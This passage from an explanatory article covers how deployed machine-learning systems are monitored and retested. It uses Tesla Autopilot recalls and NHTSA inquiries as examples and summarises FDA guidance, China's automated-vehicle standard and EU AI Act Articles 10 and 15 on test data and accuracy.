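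Between expert reviews, developers can track quantities that need no labels, such as image brightness, the share of rejected images and the share of predictions in each class. A jump in any of them is a good reason to retest. But these quantities can change harmlessly with the season, and they can stay the same while the model gets worse, for example if the labelling rule changes.

Monitoring also depends on recording the conditions in which each failure happened. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The agency has since requested monthly mileage for each driving mode, but not for each kind of visibility. Even with complete answers, it could therefore calculate an overall crash rate per mile but not a rate for driving in glare.

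Repairs also need to be tested. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million US vehicles because Autopilot's controls were insufficient to prevent misuse, and issued a software update to fix them. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, after crashes in cars that already had it. Digital Trends points out that a recall's completion rate measures how many owners received the update, not whether it worked.

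After deployment, the final test set from development is useful as a regression test, which checks that an update hasn't broken something that worked before. Developers should add every serious failure from the field to this set. The added cases are a biased sample, so developers should report results on them separately from results on the original sessions.

### What regulators ask for

US rules for driver assistance rely mostly on investigation after the fact. Skores reports that no federal rule requires these systems to record data during a crash, which often leaves manufacturers unable to report crashes properly. NTSB (2026) has called for standardised performance requirements. China has chosen to test earlier, though for more automated vehicles. Its mandatory standard for cars that drive themselves within defined operating conditions takes effect on 1 July 2027 and calls for confirmatory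 third-party testing.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews evidence on medical devices before they are sold. Its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends that manufacturers explain how they kept test data independent of development data and show that the test data represent the device's intended patients and settings. The recommendations also cover deployment and maintenance. The document is not binding and was still a draft in July 2026.

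A second document, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is final guidance on changes made after the test. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes the modifications it intends to make, how it will validate each one, and the risks of each. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. For an image model, the obvious use is retraining on images from new scanners, and the plan would have to name the test that the retrained model must pass. A plan can't cover a change nobody foresaw, such as nurses starting to photograph patients differently.

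The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act addresses similar issues for high-risk systems, once its rules for them apply. Article 10 requires that training, validation and test data be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, and that they take account of the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. A developer who tests a retinal model only on gradable photographs would have trouble showing that the test data meet these requirements.

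Article 15 requires a system to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout its life. Developers have to include the system's accuracy and the metrics they used in the instructions for use. The article doesn't set a minimum score, a number of sites or the unit to hold out, so a hospital that wants to buy a system with a declared accuracy of 95% has to ask whether that figure came from a random split of images or from twenty hospitals that the model had never seen.
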